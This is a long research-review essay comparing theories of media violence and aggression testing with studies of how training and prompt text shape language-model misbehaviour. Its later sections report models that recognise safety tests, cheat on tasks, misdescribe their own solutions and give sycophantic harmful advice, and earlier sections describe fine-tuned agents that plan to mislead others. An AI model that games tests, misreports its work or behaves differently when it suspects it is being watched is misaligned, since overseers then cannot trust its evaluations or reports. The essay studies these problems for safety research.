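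The best time to start depended on how the network produced its text. With ordinary writing, the networks that started after 20% or 60% were the safest before post-training, and the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With the software that avoids warning tags, starting at the beginning was generally better, perhaps because the network had more practice linking the tags to harmful text. Even then, the networks that started later were better at resisting one kind of attack, in which software searches for strings of characters that make a network comply.

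Networks that started on the rewritten text later also saw less of it, so timing and amount changed together. Sam and colleagues reply that more rewritten text did not consistently make the networks safer, so amount can't be the whole explanation. But the variation they report comes from sampling each network's answers several times, and retraining the networks might change which starting time looks best.

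Minder and colleagues controlled the amount of text better. They trained one network on the Assistant's comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end, and both learned to predict the same total text. Training on the comments near the end was enough to make the network resist harmful requests, but only training on them throughout improved its choices in moral dilemmas that the comments had not covered, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a drug trial if patients would then lose access to the drug.

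In those dilemmas, starting early gave an advantage of about 4 percentage points for a network with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for one with 3 billion weights and five times as much training text. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both networks are small.

If the pattern holds, adding documents late in training may be enough to change a model's behavior in situations similar to those in the documents, while changing it in less similar situations requires adding them earlier. That would explain why late insertion worked so well for Tice and colleagues but so poorly in OpenAI's chat and agent tests. Nobody has yet run the OpenAI tests on a large model trained on the documents from the beginning.

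### Dose, and documents about bad users

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (October 2026) studied the effect of training on descriptions of the people who use AI systems, rather than stories about the systems themselves. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B, a network with 32 billion weights, on about 12,000 documents claiming that most users of AI assistants want to exploit others, and another copy on matching documents claiming that most users want to help others. In one pair of documents, researchers use AI to survey a field, in one version to inform the public and in the other to mislead their funders.

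The antisocial version attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. It also behaved badly in a simulated fishery, where five agents shared a lake that could support a catch of ten tons each per month. When the researchers placed one antisocial agent among four copies of the original model, the lake ran out of fish within a year in all 15 runs. With an agent trained on the helpful users instead, the fish lasted the year in 14 of 15 runs.

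In some private notes, the antisocial agent wrote that everyone in the fishery was trying to cheat. That sounds like what Sutherland called a definition favourable to crime.

The agent might instead have copied the documents' AI assistants, which helped people exploit others. To check this, Kumar and colleagues generated a second antisocial set that described users' intentions but not the assistants' character or conduct. Software rejected documents containing certain phrases, although a few descriptions of assistants remained. An agent trained on this set also ruined the fishery every time.

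They then mixed the antisocial documents with ordinary web text so that the documents made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 100% of the training tokens, and kept the total amount of training the same. At 1%, the network endorsed the claims about exploitative users 64.4% of the time with either set of documents, compared with 13.3% after web text alone. Based on the document lengths they report, 1% is only about 120 documents, each of which the network processed about three times.

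The two sets had equal effects on stated beliefs but not on behaviour. In a trust game, the network received $10 and could send some of it to a stranger. The stranger received triple the amount sent and could return part of it or keep everything. At the 1% dose, the network sent an average of $4.38 after training on the original documents and $5.41 after training on those limited to users' intentions. When all the training text was antisocial, it sent $3.51 and $4.88 respectively.

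Descriptions of how assistants behave may therefore affect conduct in ways that beliefs about users do not. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers wrote the second set from scratch instead of deleting sentences from the first, and they trained just three networks at each dose. Beliefs also matched trusting behavior only loosely in the main experiment, where even the antisocial version sent strangers more money than the original model did, despite expressing less trust in people.

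Kumar and colleagues also trained the same model on 8,880 of Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AI. The resulting model endorsed the claims about exploitative users 7.8% of the time, barely more than the original model's 6.7%. On general questions that often expose misaligned models, its answers scored about 85 out of 100 for good conduct, compared with 23 for the antisocial version. A single agent using this model still ruined the fishery in 10 of 15 runs, and it usually took more than its share in the first month. But it never wrote down a plan to mislead the others, whereas the antisocial agent did in 38 of 56 private decisions.

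Under these conditions, training on documents about bad people did more damage than training on documents about bad AI. The two sets of documents also differed in style and subject, so the comparison doesn't prove that the users' motives made the difference. But it suggests that a developer who removes stories about evil machines could miss equally harmful text in which no machine misbehaves.

The studies do not establish a single dangerous dose. One percent of the text was about 140,000 tokens in this experiment and 5.5 billion in the one by Tice and colleagues. The stage of training also matters, since Baines and colleagues used 164 later examples to reverse the effect of 190 million tokens of midtraining documents. Those examples showed the network exactly what to do in the task the researchers then tested, while the documents only described how others had done it.

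## Brief priming and lasting learning, in people and in language models

A violent film may affect a viewer in the next few minutes differently than years of such films would, much as text in a prompt affects a language model differently than text used in training. In *Human Aggression*, Anderson and Bushman (2002) combined five earlier theories into the General Aggression Model, the best-known theory connecting the short-term and long-term effects of violent media.

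### From a bump to a habit

Suppose a man who takes offence easily is watching a fight on television in a crowded bar when a stranger bumps into him. The theory starts with two kinds of input, the person (his temper, beliefs and goals) and the situation (the television, the alcohol, the bump). Both influence his reaction through his thoughts, feelings and bodily arousal, each of which can affect the others. The fight on television may have brought violence to mind, made him irritable and raised his pulse. He may also mistake that arousal for anger at the stranger.

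When a stranger bumps into a man in a crowded room, the man's first judgement of the bump is automatic. If he has violence on his mind, he will probably take it as an attack, though he would probably have taken it as an accident if he had been thinking about how crowded the room was. He will think again only if he has the time and mental capacity, the matter is important, and he is dissatisfied with his first judgement. Otherwise he acts on impulse. Thinking again doesn't always calm him, because it can remind him of earlier insults. If he shoves the stranger, the stranger's reaction becomes part of the next situation.

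The slow part of the theory covers the lasting effects of such episodes. Anderson and Bushman describe personality as the sum of a person's "knowledge structures", which include beliefs, expectations and scripts. A script is a memory of how a kind of event usually goes, such as "someone insults you, so you hit him". A single reminder makes a script easier to recall for a short time, an effect psychologists call priming. Frequent rehearsal strengthens the script and links it to more ideas, until it comes to mind with little prompting.

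Other people can also make the change last. As a child becomes more aggressive, teachers and gentler classmates may withdraw, leaving him among more aggressive children. That could continue even if he forgot every violent programme he had seen.

### Guns, words and hostile thoughts

Researchers can test the short-term part of the theory in an hour. The usual explanation for Berkowitz and LePage's finding about guns and electric shocks is that guns bring aggressive thoughts to mind.

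In *Does the gun pull the trigger?*, Anderson, Benjamin and Bartholow (1998) tested that explanation by timing how quickly people read words aloud. Lane's *Weapons and Aggression* describes a version with 192 trials. In each trial, a computer showed either a weapon word, such as "dagger", or an unrelated word, followed by a word to read. People read aggressive words such as "destroy" faster after weapon words.

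This design can detect only a very brief effect. If "dagger" still influenced people many trials later, it would also speed up their reading after unrelated words, and the difference would shrink. There is some evidence from another subject that priming fades. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and found that reminders of death brought more death-related thoughts to mind when there was no delay before the test.

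A weapon's purpose also seems to matter. In experiments by Bushman, described in PsyPost's *Study finds guns automatically prime aggressive thoughts* (2019), photographs of Olympic shooters prompted fewer aggressive thoughts than photographs of other people with guns. Neither experiment measured behaviour.

The evidence that weapons change behaviour is much weaker. Three teams had published failed replications by 1972, as Hilgard recounts in *The weapons priming effect pt 2* (2016). A 1990 meta-analysis supported the effect, but its experiments typically had about 11 people per group. With two groups that small, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which would be enormous for an effect of this kind.

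*Effects of Weapons on Aggressive Thoughts, Angry Feelings, Hostile Appraisals* (Benjamin, Kepes and Bushman, 2017) combined fifty years of experiments and again reported more aggression after exposure to weapons. Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author’s weapons paper is flagged* reports that the researchers later discovered errors affecting at least one of the main conclusions, and that the journal published an expression of concern. Benjamin now urges "considerably more caution" about the effect on behaviour.

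He has also questioned the evidence on weapons and aggressive thoughts. In *Postscript to the Preceding* (2024), he points out that nearly all the experiments come from the theory's main proponents, their students and their associates, himself included, and use strikingly similar methods. Results from unconnected laboratories would be more convincing.

The next step in the theory is that hostile thoughts lead to hostile judgements, but a direct test gave this little support. In a 1979 experiment, people who had formed hostile sentences out of scrambled words later judged ambiguous behaviour as more hostile. The effect was about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, according to McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*. In the *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018), people who formed mostly hostile sentences rated a character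 0.08 points more hostile than people who formed few hostile sentences did, but rated ambiguous behaviour 0.08 points less hostile.

Defenders can cite *Violent Media and Hostile Appraisals*, a meta-analysis that links violent media to hostile judgements in experiments, one-off surveys and longitudinal studies, and finds no sign of publication bias. A film may well affect people more than a few scrambled sentences do. But the replication makes it doubtful that bringing hostility to mind is enough to make the man in the bar misjudge a bump.

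### Why short-term effects don't establish long-term ones

A reliable short-term effect would not show that the theory is right about lasting learning. Suppose a violent programme raises a viewer's hostility by 10 points and the increase halves every hour. After a day, less than a millionth of a point remains. Someone who watched one such programme every evening for ten years would never be much more than 10 points above normal.

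Now suppose each programme also leaves a permanent trace of 0.01 points. An experiment that tests people after twenty minutes could not detect it, yet 3,650 programmes would add 36.5 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the brief effect and the lasting trace can vary independently. We therefore can't infer whether there is a lasting trace from the size of the short-term effect, even when that effect is large or absent.

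Anderson and Bushman assume that whatever raises aggression briefly will, with repetition, raise it permanently. Rehearsal could plausibly explain this, but the claim needs separate evidence from studies that follow people over time. Those studies find a small average link between violent media and later aggression, and researchers still dispute its cause.

Ubaradka and Khanganba (2025), in *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing*, criticise experimenters for testing a theory of repeated exposure with a few minutes of play or film. Such experiments don't show how long a bias lasts, and the bias could come from a passing bad mood or stress.

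One study tested habitual users of violent media. People usually recognise happy faces more easily than angry or frightened ones, and the theory implies that violent media should weaken this advantage. The study found no sign of this among 27 players of violent games and 27 people who watched violent films or programmes. But everyone in both groups had spent at least two hours a day on violent media for a year. Without a comparison group that avoided it, the study can't rule out a modest weakening in both groups.

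Their review also contains an example of the flexibility that Lacko and colleagues criticised in the theory. Some researchers expect heavy users of violent media to notice angry faces sooner, because hostile ideas come to mind easily, while others expect the violence to have dulled their response to negative emotions.

### The same text in a prompt and in training

For language models, exposure to text in the prompt resembles priming, and training resembles lasting learning. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples in which errors in a model's earlier replies spread to later ones, and leaving the earlier replies out of the prompt prevented this. Text in the prompt has no influence once it is removed, whereas a person may stay angry after forgetting what caused the anger.

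Researchers can also give a language model the same material either in its prompt or through training. The team that discovered emergent misalignment put up to 256 of their insecure-code examples in the prompt of a copy of GPT-4o that had not been trained on them, and saw no broad misbehaviour. They had used far more examples in training, so a longer prompt might still have produced it.

In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) suspected that the null result depended on the model and the examples. He put five numbers in a prompt, then asked three Claude models to choose 20 guests for a dinner party, 100 times for each set of numbers. When the prompt contained numbers that white supremacists use as codes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more dictators and criminals, and a few of its lists contained only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a smaller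 shift, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none.

Opus, the most capable of the three models, shifted less than Sonnet, which conflicts with Abram's conclusion that more capable models are more susceptible. Even lucky numbers made Sonnet's lists somewhat darker, so the numbers' associations can't fully explain the shift. Writing a sinister guest list is also very different from giving harmful advice.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, provide stronger evidence that a prompt can change a model's general conduct. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, many of them on unrelated subjects. The rate of misaligned replies stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as excerpts from documents. It was 30 percentage points higher for money and 32 higher for sports when the same advice appeared as an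 assistant's earlier answers, with a space for the next answer. In one example of the assistant format, the model told a lonely person who had moved abroad to cut off their existing social support. With the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

Misaligned replies depended on whether the prompt encouraged the model to carry on in the same way. In a further test with the financial advice, an instruction to continue the style of the documents raised misaligned replies from 0% to 68%. The same instruction after harmless advice produced none, so the effect required both harmful text and a reason to imitate it. A system message telling the model to treat the text as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned replies from 40–56% to zero.

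Grok 4.1 was also susceptible, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often.

How text is presented can also matter in training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on certain human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. The answers may have had more effect because they show the Assistant what to do, rather than just what somebody wrote. Documents can still change a model's conduct, as the ones about exploitative users did.

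### What lasts, and what generalizes

What a model learns through training can hold up better than what it is told in a prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they either used the most convincing of 20 system prompts or trained the model on 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both methods worked well in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven.

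The two networks differed when the researchers challenged the false facts. The researchers told each network that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, or had another language model argue with it for four turns. The prompted network often abandoned the false fact, while the trained one usually defended it. Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity.

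Lasting changes to a model do not always generalize better than temporary ones. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave language models the same information by prompt and by fine-tuning, and found that the models could often apply it more flexibly when it was in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that using varied documents was important for getting a trained fact to carry over to new tasks, which may partly explain why their training generalized so well.

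A trained change isn't necessarily permanent either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the broad misalignment caused by insecure code. But after 10,000 harmless examples, Dubiński and colleagues still got misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the original training data.

Training may strengthen a character that the network could already produce. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in Qwen2.5-14B that existed before harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original network produced up to 45.4% misalignment. This resembles Anderson and Bushman's idea that a reminder and a habit draw on the same stored script. However, the experiment didn't test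 whether harmful text in a prompt activates the same pattern.

### How one trained text spreads

Training a language model on even a single text can change its answers on unrelated topics. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) generated 1,320 short texts, many of them very strange, and trained a separate copy of a model on each. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) had reported a similar effect with numbers. After learning the false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, a model also gave 79 as their running speed.

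Sun and colleagues measured the spread with a ratio, averaged over many unrelated openings on the same theme:

priming score = average of (probability of the word after training ÷ probability before)

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio for that opening is 100. Words that were surprising in their original text spread the most. A word spread very little if the network had already given it a probability above about one in a thousand in that text. This pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, 20 training steps apart.

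When the researchers put the same texts in a prompt, the relationship between surprise and spread was much weaker. They call the effect of training "priming", but psychologists use that word for a temporary effect. A change that remains in the weights is closer to what Anderson and Bushman call chronic accessibility.

The spread depends partly on how the text introduces the surprising word. Sun and colleagues rewrote the worst cases to lead up to that word in smaller steps, which reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in one family of networks and 50% in two others. The networks still learned the original texts. Explaining a shocking act in a story might similarly keep it from affecting what a model writes in other contexts, but these experiments tested names of colours, foods, jobs and places, not conduct.

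### Where the comparison breaks down

People form memories automatically. A man who gets into a bar fight will probably remember it without trying to, and repeated fights can become a habit. In the General Aggression Model, each episode is a potential learning trial, as *The Co-occurrence of Self-Harm and Aggression* explains. A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed, so it can read violent stories in a million conversations without learning anything lasting from them.

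Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next. Abram warns that harmful text could influence later conversations through these notes. That influence still comes through the prompt, and deleting the note removes it.

Conversations change a model's weights only if a developer uses them for further training, which could make a temporary effect last. Suppose a harmful prompt leads a model to give reckless advice, and the developer later trains the model on that advice without the prompt. The model would then learn to give reckless advice in ordinary conversations.

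Without that step, the brief effect and the lasting one may not occur together. GPT-4o misbehaved after training on insecure code but not after reading examples of it, while Gemini misbehaved after only reading reckless advice, with no change to its weights. A developer who tests only one kind of exposure could therefore miss a problem caused by the other.

Researchers could use a language model to test the theory's slow loop, in which repeated episodes build a habit. The model would read a violent story, act in an unrelated situation and then train on a record of what it did, repeating this hundreds of times. A second copy would read the same stories and act in the same situations but never train on the results. If only the first copy became more aggressive when no story was in the prompt, the repeated episodes would have built a habit. Researchers can't make the same comparison with children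 because they can't stop a child from remembering each episode.

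## Tests of aggression and tests of language models: do they measure harm?

Researchers would need a test of aggression to tell whether the first copy in such an experiment had become more aggressive. Psychologists have argued for decades about how to design such a test for people. They can't let volunteers injure each other, so they use tasks in which volunteers believe they can cause someone else mild pain. Much of the laboratory evidence on violent games depends on these tasks.

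### Noise blasts and hot sauce

The most common test of aggression for adults is the competitive reaction time task. Millisecond's *Competitive Reaction Time Task*, a software manual, describes a race to press a mouse button when a yellow square turns red. The volunteer believes he is racing another person, but his opponent is the computer. The loser of each round hears an unpleasant blast of noise. The volunteer chooses how loud a blast his opponent will hear, usually on a scale from 1 to 10, and in many versions how long it will last. The software sets in advance who wins each round and how loud the volunteer's own blasts will be when he loses. The original task, from 1967, used electric shocks.

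Researchers count loud blasts of noise as aggression because a common definition covers any behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid being harmed. Nobody hears the blasts, but the volunteer thinks somebody does. Aggression in this sense is much broader than violence, which usually means trying to cause serious physical harm.

A volunteer may have reasons other than aggression for choosing a loud blast, such as distracting his opponent to win. Adachi and Willoughby (2011), in *The Effect of Video Game Competition and Violence on Aggressive Behavior*, wanted to separate the effect of violence from that of competition, so they chose a measure that was not itself a contest, the hot-sauce task. The volunteer learns that another person dislikes spicy food, then decides how much hot sauce that person will get, and the amount is the score.

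The four psychologists who introduced the hot sauce task in 1999 wanted an act that could cause "direct and unambiguous physical harm" without making participants suffer, according to Improbable Research's *The Hot Sauce Paradigm* (2011). Giving someone more sauce doesn't help the volunteer win anything. The task also produces one number per person, so researchers have less choice about how to score it than they do with 25 rounds of noise.

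### How one set of choices gives several answers

Researchers have scored the noise task in many ways. Some used only the first round, because in later rounds volunteers react to the blasts they received. Others averaged all the rounds, multiplied volume by duration or by the square root of duration, or counted how often volunteers chose a volume of 8 or more. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 scoring methods in published work. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) cites a review that found more than 150.

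An invented example with two players and five rounds shows how the choice can matter:

| Game played beforehand | Volume chosen in each round | First round | Average | Settings of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 5, 9, 1, 9, 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Harmless | 5, 6, 6, 5, 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 0 |

The two players are equally aggressive if we score only the first round. The player of the harmless game is more aggressive if we score the average, and the player of the violent game is more aggressive if we count the loud blasts.

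In one of the three experiments that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, 84 people played a shooting game with either a grenade launcher and gory deaths or a toy gun that fired tennis balls. The groups did not differ significantly on 11 of the 13 scores. Players of the violent version chose volumes of 8 to 10 clearly more often, but they also chose volumes of 1 to 3 more often, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. The researchers could have reported that the violent game raised aggression, lowered it or had no effect, depending on which score they used.

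The largest of the three experiments, with 214 players, found no significant effect of violence on any of the 13 scores. The third compared people who had won a football video game with people who had lost, and the two groups differed significantly on one of six scores.

If a game had no effect and the 13 scores were independent, the chance that at least one would still reach the usual 5% threshold for significance would be

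1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

The real chance is lower, because the scores all come from the same choices and tend to rise and fall together. But a researcher who tries several scores and reports the best one will still find false effects more than 5% of the time.

Averaging the volume settings also counts each step equally, even though the higher steps add more loudness. Each step is typically 5 decibels, and perceived loudness roughly doubles with every 10 decibels, so the step from 90 to 95 adds about 16 times as much loudness as the step from 50 to 55.

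Defenders of the task see its flexibility as a strength. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) argues that this flexibility lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. For example, the first round can measure unprovoked aggression, and later rounds can measure retaliation. That is a good reason to have several scores, but having several can lead to false findings unless researchers choose which one to use before they see the results. Elson and colleagues think most changes to the task were made in good faith, but complain that researchers often didn't explain them.

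*Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) reports a more reassuring result in its title: the task's links with personality traits vary only slightly with the scoring. Different scoring methods may therefore largely identify the same people as aggressive. In the toy gun experiment, however, they gave different results on whether a game had made people more aggressive, which is the question in media research.

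### Do aggressive people give louder blasts?

Saleem, Anderson and Barlett (2015) maintain that various studies, both inside and outside the laboratory, have shown laboratory measures of aggression to be valid. One kind of evidence is that people who are aggressive in everyday life score higher on the tasks. In *A message in a bottle* (2008), 116 men could retaliate against an aggressive accomplice of the researchers by putting hot sauce and salt in food he would taste. Men with more aggressive dispositions added more.

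James Tedeschi and Brian Quigley objected that this does not make the two kinds of behaviour the same. Hot weather makes people drink more outside the laboratory and judge others more harshly inside it, but drinking is not a form of harsh judgement. Their logic is right, though a task could still be useful if it predicted violence well. To show that a film or game makes people violent, researchers would also need evidence that something that raises noise settings for an hour also raises violence outside the laboratory.

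The noise task partly measures reciprocity. In the largest experiment that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, the opponent's previous setting accounted for an average of 39% of the variation in each volunteer's choices of volume. Many versions also offer no peaceful option, such as refusing to continue, so even someone who wants to harm nobody has to choose a blast.

Participants' expectations can also affect how aggressively they behave in these tests. The men in *A message in a bottle* received different amounts of alcohol and different information about how much they had drunk. They retaliated more if they believed they had drunk more, but the actual amount made no difference. Volunteers who play a violent game and are then given a machine for punishing a stranger may likewise guess how they are expected to behave. Researchers often exclude people who become suspicious, but they can only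 exclude those they notice. Critics of the Bobo doll experiments raised the same concern about children.

These disputes suggest four questions to ask about any test of harmfulness, including tests of language models. Does the test resemble the harm that matters? Did the researchers decide how to score it beforehand? Can participants guess its purpose? Do different measures give similar results?

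### Moral priorities, measured in two ways

Developers use safety evaluations to measure how inclined a model is to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Other tests might rank the two models differently.

An experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows how much the form of a question can matter. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one character argues for giving moral priority to either future generations or people alive today, and another asks questions. In one dataset, the advocates for future generations had mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities, and the advocates for people alive today had them from other universities. A second dataset reversed this, and a third assigned the universities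 at random.

The researchers then tested the Assistant with 16 open questions about moral priorities and 24 questions that made it choose between two fictional charities:

| Training stories | Open answers that favoured the future | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite advocates for the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
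| Elite advocates for the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

On both measures, the Assistant moved towards the position of the elite advocates, which was the main hypothesis. But the two measures differ in which advocates had the larger effect. Compared with the random stories, elite advocates for the future raised the open answers by 27 percentage points and the charity choices by less than 3. Elite advocates for the present lowered the open answers by 6 points and the charity choices by 24.

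The random stories hardly changed the open answers but raised the charity choices by 53 points, even though they did not favour either position by linking it to elite universities. In the spreadsheet experiment, neutral stories caused a smaller shift of this kind, raising the choice of spreadsheet tasks from 36% to 43%. Fine-tuning on stories can therefore change a model's forced choices even when the stories lack the feature under study.

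In the charity test, the model trained on elite advocates for the *present* chose the future-focused charity 28 points more often than the original GPT-4.1 did. Without the random stories for comparison, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the Assistant had turned against the elite characters' view.

The forced choice resembles a noise task with no peaceful option, because the Assistant could not divide the money or explain that its answer depended on the details. It could do either in an open answer. The open answers aren't necessarily correct, though, because they are also only statements, and an agent with a real budget might make decisions that differ from both.

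### Cutoffs and motives

Tests of language models also leave room for flexible scoring. In *Story Imprinting*, another language model rated from 1 to 10 how well a reply matched a character's quirk. A reply counted as a match if it scored above 5 in the experiments with helpful and dismissive characters, but a score of exactly 5 was also enough in the experiment with universities and animal comparisons. Because the cutoffs differed, the percentages from the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. The difference can't easily explain why the elite characters had more influence, though, because the same cutoff applied to both groups.

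A developer can also make a model look safe by training it to refuse nearly everything. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* therefore asks researchers to define exactly what counts as passing or failing, and to count both unnecessary refusals and harmful replies as failures.

Even a correctly scored harmful reply may not reveal the disposition behind it. When the researchers repeated the sabotage experiment with Kimi-K2.6, the model gave rude users harmful advice at a rate well above zero, even when it had trained only on benign stories or on none. The researchers read some of the conversations and found that the Assistant had first given safe advice, then reversed it after the insult, seemingly because it took the insult as a rejection of the advice. This looks like sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than malice.

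A user who bypasses a circuit breaker on the Assistant's advice is in the same danger whether the Assistant was giving in to the user or retaliating. The difference matters to a developer, because training a model to stand by its advice may not reduce a tendency to retaliate. It also matters for judging what the model learned from the stories, since a model that was already sycophantic could have given the same advice without reading about a vengeful character. The noise task has the same weakness when a loud blast could express either hostility or a wish to win.

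Researchers could separate sycophancy from vengefulness by varying the insult and the disagreement independently. We would expect a sycophantic model to give in to a polite user who insists on the dangerous option, and a vengeful model to give bad advice after an insult even if the user has expressed no opinion about the advice. The fixed-message test in *Story Imprinting* covers the second case.

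### When a model suspects a test

A test of a language model can resemble real use much more closely than a noise blast resembles an assault. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and simulates how a new model would behave in them. This realism is valuable partly because some effects of training weaken in situations unlike those in the training text. It should also make the test harder for the model to recognise.

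Models often recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, outside testers at Apollo Research could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. An early version of Claude Mythos privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, this was most common in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system, such as those about resisting shutdown.

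Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 29% for the early version, which required only that the model consider the possibility of a test, not act on it.

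These figures come from cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, who objects that the report gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 test transcripts, or 2%, and never in the 430 where it acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. If it would otherwise have misbehaved at the same rate in those 430 as in the rest, the true rate is 20 in 570, or 3.5%. But if the 430 are the most tempting situations, and it would have misbehaved in a fifth of them, the true rate is 106 in 1,000, or 10.6%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the report in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment remains low.

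One outside test suggests that a model may behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a quick test of a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

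The same post shows why one measure is not enough. On a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next best model. Some of the cheating reported by the automatic graders looked at first like grader error, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, so its good score may partly reflect skill at spotting traps.

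Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would otherwise obey.

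This may explain why a single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which identified the task as a test and hinted at its purpose. The models and tasks also differed, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Language models can learn about tests from their training text. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing descriptions of particular tests and oversight methods from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models, but admits that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Even if filtering worked, a capable model could still notice that a situation was too neat to be real, much as a volunteer who has never heard of the noise task might wonder why the experimenter wants him to blast a stranger with loud noise.

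### What a sound test needs

A test of a harmful disposition, in people or in language models, should have:

- a situation close to the harm that matters, in which nobody asks for the harm and a harmless choice is available;
- a main score and a cutoff that the researchers fix before they see any results;
- a comparison group with similar but neutral exposure, as well as one with no exposure;
- at least two different kinds of measure, including one of actions and not only stated preferences;
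- variations that separate the suspected motive from others, such as malice from sycophancy or hostility from competition;
- an estimate of how much, and in which direction, guessing the purpose changes the result;
- repeated testing in unrelated situations, since a single bad act may have many causes.
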